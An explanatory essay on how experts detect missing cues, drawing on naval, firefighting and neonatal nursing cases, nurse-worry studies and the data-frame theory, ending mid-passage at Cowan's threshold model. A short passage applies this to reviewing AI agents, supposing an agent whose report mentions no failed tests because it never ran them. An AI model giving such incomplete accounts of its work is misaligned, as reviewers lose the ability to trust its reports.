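# How experts notice what is missing, and whether this helps in reviewing the work of AI agents

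## What does it mean to notice that something is missing?

Noticing that something is missing means treating the absence of an expected thing as information. A nurse, a ship's officer or an editor can learn that something is wrong because an event did not happen or an item is not there, and researchers who interview experienced people about their work hold that expertise makes this easier. People can now also use this skill to review the work of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task of several steps and then report the result, because such work can lack things it should contain. There is little direct evidence on whether experience helps in this kind of review as it does on a ship or a hospital ward.

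*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) uses a story from the 1991 Gulf War to show that the absence of an event can be an important piece of data. A US naval commander aboard an AEGIS cruiser, a warship built around a radar and missile-defence system, received a report that the Iraqis had fired an Exocet anti-ship missile in his general direction. He quickly prepared his crew to defend the ship, then noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about a missile. If the launch was real, every ship nearby should have been detecting the missile and warning the others. He judged that the report was probably wrong, which it was, so he turned most of his attention to other matters but kept the ship in a defensive posture.

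*Problem detection* belongs to naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people judge and decide in real settings, under time pressure and uncertainty. The field took shape in the 1980s, when Gary Klein and other psychologists began asking fireground commanders about real fires instead of giving people prepared choices in a laboratory. It produced a model of expert judgement, the recognition-primed decision model, and an interview technique, the critical decision method, which supplied most of the incidents in the paper. Because memory distorts events, Klein and colleagues treat the interview accounts as a source of hypotheses, not as accurate records. They also reviewed more than 1,000 incidents without coding them or counting how often anything occurred. The Exocet story is therefore good evidence that experts describe their reasoning in this way, but it doesn't show how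 many commanders would have missed the silence.

### Cues, expectancies and gaps

A cue is a piece of information that a person uses to judge a situation. The first report of the missile was a cue. The lack of messages from the other ships was also a cue, but an absent cue, meaning an event or sign that the commander expected and that did not appear. Some authors call this a "negative cue". An absent cue depends on an expectancy, which is what a person assumes, knowingly or not, will soon happen or is present if the situation is as they think. The commander's expectancy was that if an Exocet was in the air, the radio would soon be busy. When what he heard did not fit, he had an expectancy violation, a mismatch between an expectancy and what a person observes. Something unexpectedly present can also cause one, such as an aircraft on the radar in a sector that should be empty.

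An expectancy differs from a wish, so good news can violate one. No one on the cruiser wanted to hear that a missile was coming, but the quiet radio still violated an expectancy. Klein and colleagues think people detect problems more through gaps between what they observe and what they expect than through gaps between what they observe and what they want.

An absent cue is different from data that nobody collected, though the two are easy to confuse. Klein and colleagues mention a petrochemical plant with no temperature probe at a key point in the process, which deprives the operator of an early sign of trouble. The missing reading is not an absent cue, because the operator was not expecting one. Similarly, the cruiser's silent radio would have meant nothing if the ship had been alone in that stretch of sea. *Making Absence Visible* (Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues, 2026) makes the same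 distinction for charts and datasets. It treats nulls and incomplete rows as faults of data collection, and it uses "absence" for cases where the data is complete but a category the viewer has reason to expect does not appear. The paper adds that a chart can hide the difference, since a missing bar may stand for a true zero or for something no one measured.

Noticing that something is missing also differs from noticing an odd cue that is present. In another incident from *Problem detection*, an experienced nurse walked past an incubator and saw at once that the baby's colour was off and its skin mottled. The baby was developing sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, and the trainee in charge of it had not seen the pattern. Spotting it took expertise, and the baby's appearance violated an expectancy about how a healthy newborn looks, but the mottled skin was there to be seen. The distinction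 is not always this clear. The nurse also noticed that the baby's heel was still bleeding several minutes after a blood test, which could be described as blood that was present or as clotting that had not happened. Either way, she could see the bleeding, while the commander had no such visible cue.

An invented example helps define three more terms. Suppose the commander asks an officer for a written summary of the alert. Standing orders require the officer to call a neighbouring ship before writing it, and to include the time, source and bearing of the supposed launch. If the summary has no bearing, it contains an omission, which means that required content is missing from a finished piece of work. If it gives the wrong bearing, it contains a commission error, which is content that is present and wrong. If the officer never makes the call, he has skipped a step, which means he has not carried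 out a required action, whether or not the finished work shows it.

That last clause matters to whoever checks the summary. If the form has a box for the neighbouring ship's answer, the skipped call leaves a blank that the reader can notice. If it has no such box, the page is complete and accurate, with no sign that the call was skipped. The officer might also write that he had contacted the other ship, which would add a very plausible commission error to the omission. A reader with the radio log can catch all three cases, but a reader with only the page can reliably catch just the blank.

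### When silence is evidence

Whether an absence is informative depends on three conditions:

1. The sign would probably appear if the hypothesis were true.
2. The observer would probably observe the sign if it appeared.
3. The observer holds the expectation, and so has a reason to treat its absence as a result.

The first two are matters of probability, which the Exocet case can illustrate. The numbers below are invented; Klein and colleagues give none. Four ships are close enough to detect a missile. Each crew would report a real missile with probability 0.8, and would mistakenly report one with probability 0.02 if there were none. The crews act independently.

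If the missile is real, each ship stays silent with probability 0.2, and all four stay silent with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. If there is no missile, all four stay silent with probability 0.98⁴, or about 0.922. Silence from all four ships is therefore about 576 times as probable without a missile as with one. This figure is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts an observation than another does.

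Most of that strength comes from the number of ships. One silent ship is worth only 0.98/0.2, or 4.9 to 1, and multiplying the ratios for four silent ships gives 576 to 1. One ship reporting a missile would be worth 0.8/0.02, or 40 to 1, in the other direction. With these figures, the ratio for a single report is about eight times as large as the ratio for a single silence, even without any human bias.

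To judge whether the first report is true, the commander also has to combine the likelihood ratio with what he believed before he listened. Suppose he put the odds at 9 to 1 that the report was true. After four silences the odds are 64 to 1 that it was false, which leaves about a 1.5% chance that a missile is on its way.

So far the example has assumed that every message sent reaches the cruiser. Suppose there is instead a 5% chance that the ships' shared radio link is down, which would produce silence whether or not there is a missile. The probability of silence given a real missile rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016, or about 0.052, more than thirty times its earlier value. The probability of silence given no missile hardly changes, so the ratio falls from 576 to about 18.

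| Chance that the shared link is down | Probability of silence if the missile is real | Probability of silence if there is no missile | Ratio in favour of "no missile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.922 | 576 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.0026 | 0.922 | 355 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.0515 | 0.926 | 18 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.5008 | 0.961 | 1.9 to 1 |

With the same starting odds of 9 to 1 that the missile is real, a ratio of 18 lowers the probability to about one in three. Someone who reasoned this way would doubt the report but still keep the crew at their defensive stations. The commander did the same, although nothing in the account suggests that he worked with figures. More ships would not have helped him much, because a failed link would cut off forty ships as easily as four. If the link has a 5% chance of failure, the ratio can never exceed 20 to 1, however many crews fail to call.

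Testing the channel does help. If the commander hears routine traffic from the other ships, or asks one of them for a radio check and gets an answer, the chance of a dead link might drop to 0.1%, and the same four silences are worth 355 to 1 again. *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) gives an everyday example. A shopper smells no durian, a fruit with a very strong odour, and concludes that the shop has none. Then she wonders whether her nose is working, so she picks up a mandarin and sniffs it. Smelling the mandarin confirms that her nose works, so she is right to be more confident that the shop has no durians, even though the mandarin itself is no evidence about them.

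Mazor builds on this to make a general claim that to represent something as absent, a person must know that they would know if it were present. He borrows a definition from the linguist Benoît de Cornulier, on which John knows whether something is the case if he would know it were it so, and he knows that he would. This second condition concerns John and his senses rather than the outside world, and he can be wrong about it. Schipper and Mazor (2025), in *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility*, measured such a mistake. In their detection task, small stimuli were easier to see than big ones, and people who reported seeing a stimulus were more confident when it was small. But people who reported that nothing was there were more confident when the stimulus they were looking for was big, because they believed that a big one would have been easier to spot. This difference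 shrank as the experiment went on and they learned how well they could see.

The same arithmetic applies to reviewing an AI agent's work, though this is an inference, since neither paper studied it. An agent's report that mentions no failed tests is reassuring only if the agent ran the tests and would have reported a failure. If there is a fair chance that it never ran them, the reviewer, like the commander with a doubtful radio, can conclude less from hearing nothing.

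The third condition is psychological. A recruit beside the commander would have heard the same silence, and on the invented figures it would have been equally strong evidence, at 576 to 1. But he would have had no reason to work that out unless he knew that ships warn one another. Laboratory work on the feature-positive effect suggests that the recruit is more typical than the commander. The effect is that people and animals learn from and use the presence of a feature more readily than its absence.

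Expectations also differ in how exact they are. Mazor points out that a missing J is obvious between an I and a K, where the reader knows what belongs there, but much harder to be sure of in a display where the letter could have been anywhere. A shopper who knows which shelf the shop uses for durians can tell with one glance whether it has any. The commander's expectation was fairly exact, since he knew who should be calling, what about, and roughly when.

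### Seen or inferred?

Everything above treats noticing an absence as a kind of inference, but philosophers disagree about whether it is. Farennikova (2013), in *Seeing absence*, argues that people literally see absences. When someone looks at a café table from which their laptop has been taken, they see at once that it is gone, because vision compares the scene with an expected image of the laptop and registers the mismatch. Martin and Dokic (2013), in *Seeing Absence or Absence of Seeing?*, reject both this view and the view that the experience is merely a belief. They take it to be a feeling, akin to surprise, about one's own mental state. Mumford (2021), in *Absence and Nothing*, holds that people can see only what is there, and that seeming to see an absence is a useful illusion, an inference that feels like perception. Ordóñez Angulo (2024), in *Absence and objectivity*, replies that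 the experience can be accurate if an absence is not thought of as a kind of object. He also relays an objection to each of two rival views. A bereaved person may experience the same absence in room after room without surprise, which counts against making surprise essential. And a person who learns that a magician's mirrors are hiding the laptop will still experience it as gone, which is a problem for equating the experience with a belief. Brain recordings have so far addressed only a small part of the question. Barnett and Fleming (2026), in *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, found that brain activity when people report seeing no striped patch in visual noise is largely distinct from the pattern for the number zero. That fits a boundary between perceiving an absence and thinking about one, but failing to see faint stripes is very different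 from noticing that a laptop is gone, and according to the journal's assessment, the design of the tasks may explain part of the difference. Inference seems the better description of the commander's case, since it took knowledge of naval practice to recognize that the silence meant something. The accounts come closest to agreeing on the role of expectation, which Farennikova places in the expected image and Mumford in the comparison behind the illusion.

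## How do experienced firefighters, nurses and commanders detect trouble?

The naval commander could doubt the report of an Exocet only because he already knew how a real launch would sound on the radio. Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how experienced people form and use such expectations. He and his colleagues built the model to explain how fire officers choose an action, and its account of how they detect trouble was a by-product. An officer who recognizes a situation also knows roughly what should happen next, so he has a chance to notice when it doesn't.

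### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, set out the model after interviewing fire officers for the US Army Research Institute. In its later form it runs as follows:

1. The officer recognizes the situation as typical. He rarely thinks of one particular earlier fire. After hundreds of house fires the separate cases have merged into a prototype, a general picture of how such fires look and develop.
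2. Recognition brings four things with it: the cues worth watching, expectancies about what will happen, goals that make sense, and a usual course of action.
3. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the action and looks for the point where it would go wrong. Klein's term for this is mental simulation.
4. If the action works in his imagination, he orders it. If it almost works he modifies it, and if it fails he moves on to the next most typical action. He does not set several options side by side.
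5. If an expectancy fails, he reassesses the situation and looks for more information, because he may have misread what he is dealing with.

*A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from Klein's company ShadowBox Training, divides the process into two loops, one for matching the pattern and one for simulating the action, and places the check on expectations in the matching loop. In the simpler 1988 version, goals and cues helped the officer find the match, which gave him expectations and a queue of actions. Klein and colleagues included no step for a failed expectation in their summary of the model, although some of their own interviews described expectations that failed.

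One of those interviews concerned a fire in a plastics factory. The commander saw smoke coming from the front of the building, took it for a simple fire and had his crew aim their hoses at the source of the smoke. He knew that smoke turns whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is hitting the seat of the fire, the place where it is burning. After about 30 seconds he still saw no white smoke and began to worry that he didn't know where the seat was. He concluded that the fire was further inside and sent men up to open the roof. They reported that a back section felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to an inexperienced person, so he went up to check. He then ordered everyone off because the fire was probably right underneath them.

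The white smoke is an absent cue in the strict sense, and the case follows the model closely. The commander recognized a type of fire, so he knew to watch for white smoke and roughly how long it should take to appear. When it did not appear in that time, he changed his mind first about where the fire was and then about what to do.

Mental simulation lets an officer notice trouble before it happens. A rescue commander came upon a crashed car with an unconscious driver inside and no working doors. Firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutter, which was standard procedure, but he had noticed that the roof supports were severed. He spent a few seconds imagining his crew pushing the roof off, lifting the driver and supporting the driver's back, went through it again, and gave the order. The plan worked. Another commander had to secure a semi-conscious woman hanging from a sign support on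 a highway overpass. In under a minute he considered two standard harnesses, rejected each because his crew would have had to attach it from the front, and chose a belt that firefighters use on ladders. The belt was too big, and she slipped through it, but a crew below caught her. He realized only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked. He had found real faults in the harnesses by imagining them in use, but he could not test the rope this way because he had not thought of it.

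### What the fireground study counted

The 1988 study covered 26 officers who had an average of 23 years' experience and at least 12 each. They described 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, chosen because each was challenging or unusual. The researchers divided these into 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else, and sorted them by how he had decided what to do. One fire, at an oil pumping station, lasted a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen, so the researchers also reported figures that excluded it.

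| How the officer arrived at the action | All decision points (156) | Without the pumping station (134) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the situation as typical | 127 (81%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared two or more options | 18 (12%) | 10 (7%) |
| Constructed a new option | 11 (7%) | 7 (5%) |

The officers made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute, by their own estimate. Many would not have called them decisions. According to ShadowBox Training, the first chief Klein interviewed said he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief said it wasn't written down.

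That reply points to a weakness in the figures. If an officer could think of no alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes they proposed alternatives themselves. Much of the 81% therefore consists of moments that the researchers, not the officers, identified as choices. The researchers also did not formally check whether two coders would classify the same moment the same way. In their favour, the result contradicted their own prediction that officers would compare just two options at a time, which they had thought a radical hypothesis. Their interviewers probed for deliberation first, but the officers kept insisting that they had not deliberated.

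The pumping station fire suggests that commanders struggle when they can't recognize a situation. The chiefs had no prototype for a 50-foot wall of burning oil, so they did not know what to expect from it. They argued over options for two days, took the third day off to plan, and got the fire under control largely because they brought in consultants who had seen such fires before and recognized at once what to do.

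In Klein and colleagues' study, the most telling result about missing cues is that a mismatch with the prototype made the officer reassess the situation at only three of 156 decision points. The study is substantial evidence that experienced officers report acting on recognition, but it contains only a handful of stories, one of which became famous, about how they notice that their recognition was wrong.

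### The basement fire

A firefighter led his men into a burning house, found what seemed to be the seat of the fire at the back, and sprayed water on it. The water didn't have the effect he expected, so he backed off and tried again. Around then he noticed that the house was getting intensely hot and very quiet. He told the interviewers that he'd had no idea what was going on, but he suddenly ordered his crew out. Less than a minute after they left, the floor collapsed. The main fire had been burning in the basement, and he had never suspected it.

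According to a retelling in the magazine BCA (2015), the man was a lieutenant, the house had one storey, and the visible fire was in the kitchen. He first pulled his men back to the living room to regroup, then ordered the evacuation from there because something felt wrong. In this version the fire "just kept roaring back", which must be a figure of speech if the house was as quiet as he remembered.

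Three expectancies seem to have failed:

- Water on the seat of a fire should bring it under control, and this water did not.
- A fire of the size he could see should not have made the house so hot.
- A fire producing that much heat should have been loud, and the house was quiet.

The water's lack of effect and the lack of noise were absences, whereas the heat was something he could feel. Quiet is normal in a house, and might be normal in a room with a small fire. The silence became evidence only when the temperature implied a large fire, just as the silent radio became evidence only after someone had reported a missile. A basement fire explains all three cues, because the water was landing in the wrong place and the heat was coming from a fire that the crew could neither see nor properly hear.

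The lieutenant attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues inferred instead that "the mismatch was the cue", since heat, sound and the effect of water normally go together. Their explanation is plausible, but they supplied the link between what the lieutenant reported noticing and what he ordered. He also detected the problem without identifying it. He left because his picture of the fire no longer made sense, and he learned about the basement only from the collapse.

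### The neonatal nurses

Beth Crandall and Roberta Calderwood used similar interviews with 19 nurses in neonatal intensive care, who watch newborns for early signs of illness. One nurse described the baby with sepsis. She was supervising a trainee who had nearly finished her orientation and was doing most of the care. The experienced nurse noticed the baby's mottled skin, a heel that would not stop bleeding and a slightly rounded belly, and she saw from the chart that its temperature was unstable. When she asked how the baby was doing, the trainee said it seemed kind of sleepy. The nurse went straight to the doctor, who started antibiotics and ordered cultures.

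The trainee had seen the baby's temperature falling. It had fallen at each of four readings, but she did not realize what the pattern meant and turned up the heat in the incubator, as if the baby were merely cold. In *Problem detection*, Klein and colleagues argue that she could probably also have told normal skin from mottled skin, but did not know that these signs together look like sepsis. The experienced nurse was worried at first glance and then looked for other signs. Klein and colleagues deny that she simply added up symptoms until she had enough.

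Another nurse in the same study was looking after an unusually large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaky. She suspected low blood sugar, which is more common in big babies. A test strip put the level between 45 and 90, above the critical threshold of 45, but she didn't believe it. She repeated the test several times, wondering whether the strips were faulty or whether she had washed the blood off with hot water instead of cold. Finally, she asked a passing laboratory worker to run a proper test, which gave a reading of 25.

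*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) describes the same kind of expertise in detecting necrotizing enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease of newborns. The disease can begin in several ways, each involving seemingly small changes in the baby's condition. But nearly every baby in intensive care shows some of these changes at some point, whether or not it has the disease. Experienced nurses therefore follow subtle cues over time and watch for clusters of them. According to Miletello, the instructional nursing literature did little to teach new nurses how to do this.

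### Absent cues and subtle ones

Such stories are mixed evidence that experts notice what is missing, although writers often use them to show this. The incidents differ in what first alerted the person or made them think again.

| Incident | What raised the concern | Absent or present |
|---|---|---|
| Exocet report | No warnings from other ships | Absent |
| Plastics factory | No white smoke after about 30 seconds | Absent |
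| Basement fire | Ineffective water, quiet, intense heat | Two absences and one presence |
| Baby with sepsis | Odd colour, mottled skin, rounded belly, falling temperature, sleepiness, bleeding | Nearly all present |
| Baby with low blood sugar | Pallor, sweating, shaking | Present |
| Apartment-house fire | Smoke from the eaves at the front | Present |
| Naval exercise | More than 30 aircraft on a new bearing | Present |

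In the apartment-house fire, another of the 1988 incidents, the commander found the fire in a laundry chute and expected to stop it from the second floor. Then he saw smoke at the top of the building, realized the fire had spread past him, and switched his crews from putting it out to searching for residents.

Experts do not always act on an absence they notice, as the naval exercise shows. According to Klein and colleagues, an AEGIS cruiser was expecting a raid by about 40 aircraft when six appeared. The commander's experience had given him an expectation, but it also gave him a good reason why the rest had not arrived yet, since large raids often fly in small groups. He took the six for the lead flight, and the absence of more than 30 aircraft did not worry him much. The six were a feint, and by the time the main raid appeared from another direction, it was too late to intercept it at a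 safe distance.

The nurse's case is harder to classify than the table suggests. If the trainee turned up the incubator between readings, the baby should have warmed up but didn't, so an expected effect was missing, as it was when water did nothing to the house fire. Sleepiness is also partly a lack of normal movement. But the nurse first noticed the baby's mottled skin, which was a visible sign.

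The cases support a narrower claim than the usual one, which is that experienced people sometimes detect trouble through an absence, most clearly when they are waiting for a particular sign. In *Problem detection*, Klein and colleagues quote two people who made a habit of setting time limits. When things were not going as fast as expected, a wildland firefighter set "an egg timer" in his mind and decided to withdraw if conditions kept deteriorating. A surgeon removing a gallbladder through small incisions would give the team another five minutes to identify the cystic duct, and switch to open surgery if they had not found it. A deadline makes it hard to overlook that something has not happened. Much of the remaining expertise in these stories consists of understanding faint or scattered signs that are present, and someone could be very good at this without being especially good at noticing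 what is missing.

### The critical decision method and its limits

Most of these incidents come from the critical decision method or the earlier interviews it grew out of. The method takes a person back through one difficult incident several times. First the person gives a brief overview. The interviewer then builds a timeline, goes through it again to find the important judgements and the information available for each, and ends with hypothetical questions, such as what would have happened if a cue had been different. In the 1988 interviews, which took about two hours, the officer told the whole story without interruption before any questions. The interviewers then asked what he had been seeing, hearing and thinking at a given moment. They tried not to ask why he had done something, because people who have to explain their own behaviour tend to speculate.

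This reduces the problem of memory but cannot remove it. Of the 32 incidents, 19 had happened within the past year and 11 were more than three years old. An officer who knows that a floor collapsed may find it easier to remember the heat that should have warned him. How an interviewer organizes the material also matters. In the 1988 report, Klein and colleagues use the plastics-factory fire in one part to illustrate the commander's skill at reading smoke and roofs, and in another to illustrate poor communication. The captain on the roof felt that the commander had not taken his warning seriously, and had to climb down and repeat it in person.

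The choice of incidents is a bigger problem. Suppose two lieutenants each attend 1,000 fires, five of which are burning unseen below the floor. Both feel uneasy at four of these five and pull their crews out, but one also feels uneasy at 100 ordinary fires and the other at none. If asked for a memorable incident, both would describe pulling a crew out in time, although a crew would be much wiser to trust the lieutenant who had no false alarms. The interviews leave out false alarms and are unlikely to include all the misses. A few officers did choose incidents that had ended in disappointment, but an officer who missed the signs of a basement fire may not have survived to be interviewed.

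The nurse who distrusted the test strip explained away a measurement that contradicted her, and the case became an example of expertise because she was right. If the laboratory had found a normal level, the same persistence would have looked like stubbornness, and the case probably would never have become a story about good judgement. In *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, a review of Klein's book on the subject, Collins accepts that stories can communicate subtle points of expertise but thinks it "a step too far" to use them to reliably identify causes and effects.

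Klein and his co-authors largely accept this, and as early as 1988 they offered their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) explains that researchers in the field went out to fire stations anyway because laboratory conditions were not very representative of the settings in which people would have to apply the theories.

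The 1988 paper also answers the complaint about unusual incidents. It argues that hard cases should involve more deliberation than routine ones, so choosing them would, if anything, make recognition look rarer than it is. This defends the 81% figure quite well, but it doesn't support the claim about detecting trouble. People remember the day when a feeling of unease saved their crew much better than the many days when it came to nothing, so choosing unusual incidents makes unease look more reliable than it is.

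### Nurses' worry, with the misses and false alarms counted

A fairer test is to record the judgement first and then see what happens. Many hospitals make this possible by letting nurses call a rapid response team, a group with expertise in critical care, simply because they are worried about a patient. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22 articles on the subject and noted that the meaning of worry is still not always clear. An earlier systematic review, *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, broke worry down into ten indicators, based mainly on observational and qualitative studies.

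Dutch researchers turned such indicators into the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score. *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) followed 3,522 surgical patients, of whom 102 died unexpectedly or had an unplanned transfer to intensive or high-dependency care. Nurses recorded their worry every shift and whenever they felt it. Even among patients whose vital signs had changed only slightly, nurses had expressed worry significantly more often about those who later died or were transferred in this way.

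However, an earlier analysis of the same patients found that nurses' worry alone predicted deterioration less well than a conventional early warning score, which a nurse calculates from vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. The analysis measured how often a patient who later deteriorated scored higher than one who did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Worry alone reached 0.81 and the conventional score 0.86. Worry, its indicators and the conventional score together reached 0.91, so the nurses seem to have known something that the vital signs did not show.

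*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) covered 18,727 sets of normal vital signs. Nurses expressed worry at 605 of them, about 3%, and called a doctor 62 times. More than half of those calls led to an intervention that the patient needed. This is a respectable result given the normal readings, but it covers only the worries that led to a call. The outcome of the other 543 is unclear, and the researchers could not determine whether worry led to an overuse of medical help.

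*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale with the National Early Warning* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest count of misses and false alarms. Nurses at a Belgian hospital rated 313 patients on nine signs of deterioration. Within 24 hours, ten of the patients died, needed an urgent resuscitation call or made an unplanned move to intensive care. The table compares the nurses' scale with the National Early Warning Score, a widely used score based on vital signs, counting 5 points or more on either as an alarm.

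| | Nurses' scale | National Early Warning Score |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events caught, out of 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Serious events missed | 1 | 7 |
| False alarms, out of 303 patients without such an event | 22 | 8 |
| Share of all alarms that were false | 71% | 73% |

The nurses' scale caught 90% of serious events (its sensitivity) and correctly raised no alarm for 92.7% of the other patients (its specificity). Even so, seven in ten alarms were false, because only 3% of patients had a serious event. An alarm was about 12 times as likely for a patient who was going to have a serious event as for one who was not, but multiplying such low odds by 12 raises the probability to only 29%. A fire lieutenant whose unease was equally accurate would also pull his crew out of many houses with sound floors.

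The sensitivity figures are based on only ten patients. A standard 95% confidence interval for nine out of ten runs from about 56% to almost 100%, and for three out of ten from about 7% to 65%, so the real gap between the scales could be much smaller than it looks. Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on the outcome chosen. At least 12 of the 22 patients with a false alarm either had a visit from the rapid response team or had a doctor place new limits on their treatment. These may have been sick patients whom staff helped in time, or patients who got this attention because a worried nurse called. Transfers to intensive care have the same problem, since a nurse's worry can help cause the transfer it is supposed to predict, and prompt treatment can prevent a transfer and make a correct worry look mistaken.

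*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), a Mayo Clinic study, is the best evidence here on whether experience improves these judgements. Nurses scored their worry from 0 to 4 for each patient on each shift, over 31,159 patient-shifts, and identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined each case afterwards, and a majority of them confirmed 380 (77%). The figure was 68% for nurses with less than a year of experience and 79% for the rest. Experience therefore made a modest difference, although this comparison is between first-year nurses and all the others, not just those with decades of practice.

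The 77% is far higher than the Belgian 29% mostly because the standard was easier to meet. Romero-Brufau and colleagues counted a nurse as right if the reviewers thought the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. Transfer to intensive care is a harder standard. A worry score of 3 or 4 raised the risk of transfer 17-fold, from 0.15% to 2.6% per patient-day, but a transfer was still very unlikely on any given day. The reviewers also examined only the cases that nurses had flagged, so the comparison between newer and more experienced nurses covers false alarms and can't show which group missed more cases.

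These numbers are much better evidence of skill than the interviews, but they mostly measure the skill of the nurse who saw the mottled skin. The nine items on the Belgian scale include a change in skin colour, a staring gaze, restlessness and an altered facial expression. A couple, such as being less responsive, depend on knowing how the patient normally behaves. In the Dutch score, eight of the nine indicators are things like breathing, temperature, pain, agitation and the patient's own complaints. The ninth, an "unexpected trajectory", comes closest to an expectancy violation. A nurse might tick it because a patient has not started eating or walking when he should have, or because he has suddenly become feverish. Neither scale records whether an alarm began with something missing or something the nurse saw, so the rates cannot be split between the two.

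## How does the data-frame account explain the detection of a missing cue?

In the recognition-primed decision model, the officer reassesses the situation when an expectancy fails. The model doesn't explain why one person begins to doubt when an expected sign fails to appear, while another decides that the sign is late. Klein and his colleagues address this in a later theory, the data-frame account of sensemaking (the effort to understand a situation). According to the theory, people understand events through a frame, such as a story or a map, and the frame gives them their expectancies. When an expected cue does not appear, they may start to doubt the frame. They then either explain the absence away or look for a frame that fits better.

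### Frames and data

*FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) reports on the US Army project that produced the data-frame theory between 2001 and 2004. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) argues that people trying to understand events always begin with some viewpoint, however minimal. A 2007 chapter by Klein, Phillips, Rall and Peluso sets out the theory at greater length. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an article for business readers, summarizes and quotes that chapter.

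A frame is the structure a person uses to explain the data and decide what counts as data. It can be a story about how an accident happened, a map, a plan, or a script (a familiar sequence of events). A few pieces of data suggest a frame, and the frame then determines what else the person looks for, connects or ignores.

In one of the chapter's examples, from a Marine Corps exercise, a young sergeant watching a stretch of desert saw an enemy tank take cover and reported it. A brigadier general observing the exercise saw the same tank, but he knew that tanks rarely operate alone. He searched the places where a second tank would probably be and found one. He kept searching this way until he had located a whole camouflaged tank company and its logistics command post. The sergeant saw the rest of the desert as empty, but the general's frame led him to expect other tanks nearby, so not seeing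 them made him look harder. If a thorough search had found nothing, the missing tanks would have given him a reason to doubt the frame.

The data that first suggest a frame are its anchors. Matuschak writes in *Klein et al*, a set of reading notes on the chapter, that a frame usually has no more than three or four. An Army captain trying to understand a collision between two helicopters began with one anchor, that the accident had happened at night, and suspected the pilots' night-vision goggles. When he heard about bad weather, he blamed that instead, and when he learned that one helicopter was carrying a load on a sling, he based a third explanation on the load. But the loaded helicopter had been at the back of the formation, and he expected the least agile aircraft to lead. He was satisfied only when he learned that a change of wind had forced the group into an unrehearsed U-turn, with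 the loaded helicopter at the rear.

### Six things people do with a frame

Sieck and colleagues distinguish six activities, which need not happen in a fixed order:

- **Elaborating.** The person accepts the frame and fills in its gaps, as the general did when he searched for the other tanks.
- **Questioning.** The person starts to doubt the frame because the data are inconsistent, something is unusual, or an expectancy has failed.
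- **Preserving.** The person keeps the frame and explains away whatever doesn't fit, for example by deciding that an instrument is faulty.
- **Comparing.** The person considers two or more frames and looks for evidence that would distinguish them.
- **Seeking a frame.** The person has no adequate frame and looks for anchors from which to build one.
- **Reframing.** The person replaces the frame, which may mean changing goals or going back to data that seemed irrelevant before.

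A missing cue mainly leads people to question their frame, because it violates an expectancy. But an absence may be most useful for comparing frames. On the cruiser, the silence helped distinguish "a missile is coming" from "the report is wrong". Someone who considered only the second frame would have had no reason to listen. According to Commoncog, experts can compare only two or three frames at once before their performance suffers. Expert doctors avoid getting stuck on a wrong diagnosis by grouping diseases that share symptoms and comparing them to rule some out.

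### One missing response, from expectancy to reframing

Another case from the chapter shows the activities taking place over an afternoon. A neonatal intensive care nurse was looking after a premature baby she knew well. The baby was usually alert, was feeding, no longer needed a drip, and had had good laboratory results that morning. The nurse's frame was a premature baby doing well, and it included the specific expectation that the baby would respond when her mother held her.

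At 2:30 the mother picked up the baby, who lay there and half looked at her. When they lifted the baby's arm, it fell back without resistance. The monitors, blood pressure and feeding were all normal, so nearly everything except the missing response still fitted the frame. The nurse, who knew the baby, started to doubt that she was well. A nurse who had never met her might well have seen a sleepy infant.

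The nurse could then explain the limpness away or look for another frame, and she did some of both. At about 3:50 the baby's colour began to change. Around 4:00 the nurse found undigested food in the baby's stomach, which was usually empty between feeds, and thought that perhaps the feed hadn't settled because the mother had been holding her. By 5:00 the baby was grey, and her breathing paused and her heartbeat slowed more often. The staff gave her suppositories in case she only needed to pass a stool. Her swollen belly shrank, but she stayed grey. They put her back on oxygen and repeated the laboratory tests, which showed an infection.

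Explaining something away was not simply a mistake here, because giving the suppositories tested an innocent explanation, and the baby's colour counted against it. The nurse who distrusted a normal blood-sugar reading also preserved her frame, and she was right. Sieck and colleagues mostly describe how preserving a frame fails, such as when people distort data or fixate on a wrong frame. Their model gives no rule for telling a sensible excuse from a bad one at the time. Whether an excuse is sensible depends on whether it leads to a check, and on what the person does if the check fails.

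Commoncog reads the case as a comparison between two frames, "this baby is fine" and "this baby has sepsis", but the nurse did not mention suspecting an infection before the results came back. She recalled knowing that the baby was not acting normally, and later that the baby was in trouble. Her story also fits a simpler explanation, that the signs accumulated until she could no longer ignore them.

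### Cowan's threshold and the reply

David Cowan, in a 1986 article in a management journal, proposed just such an explanation. In his model, people compare what they observe with what they want, and small discrepancies accumulate. Once the total passes a threshold, the person notices and decides whether it amounts to a problem. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the sizes of the discrepancies and T is the threshold, the person notices when

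d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≥ T.

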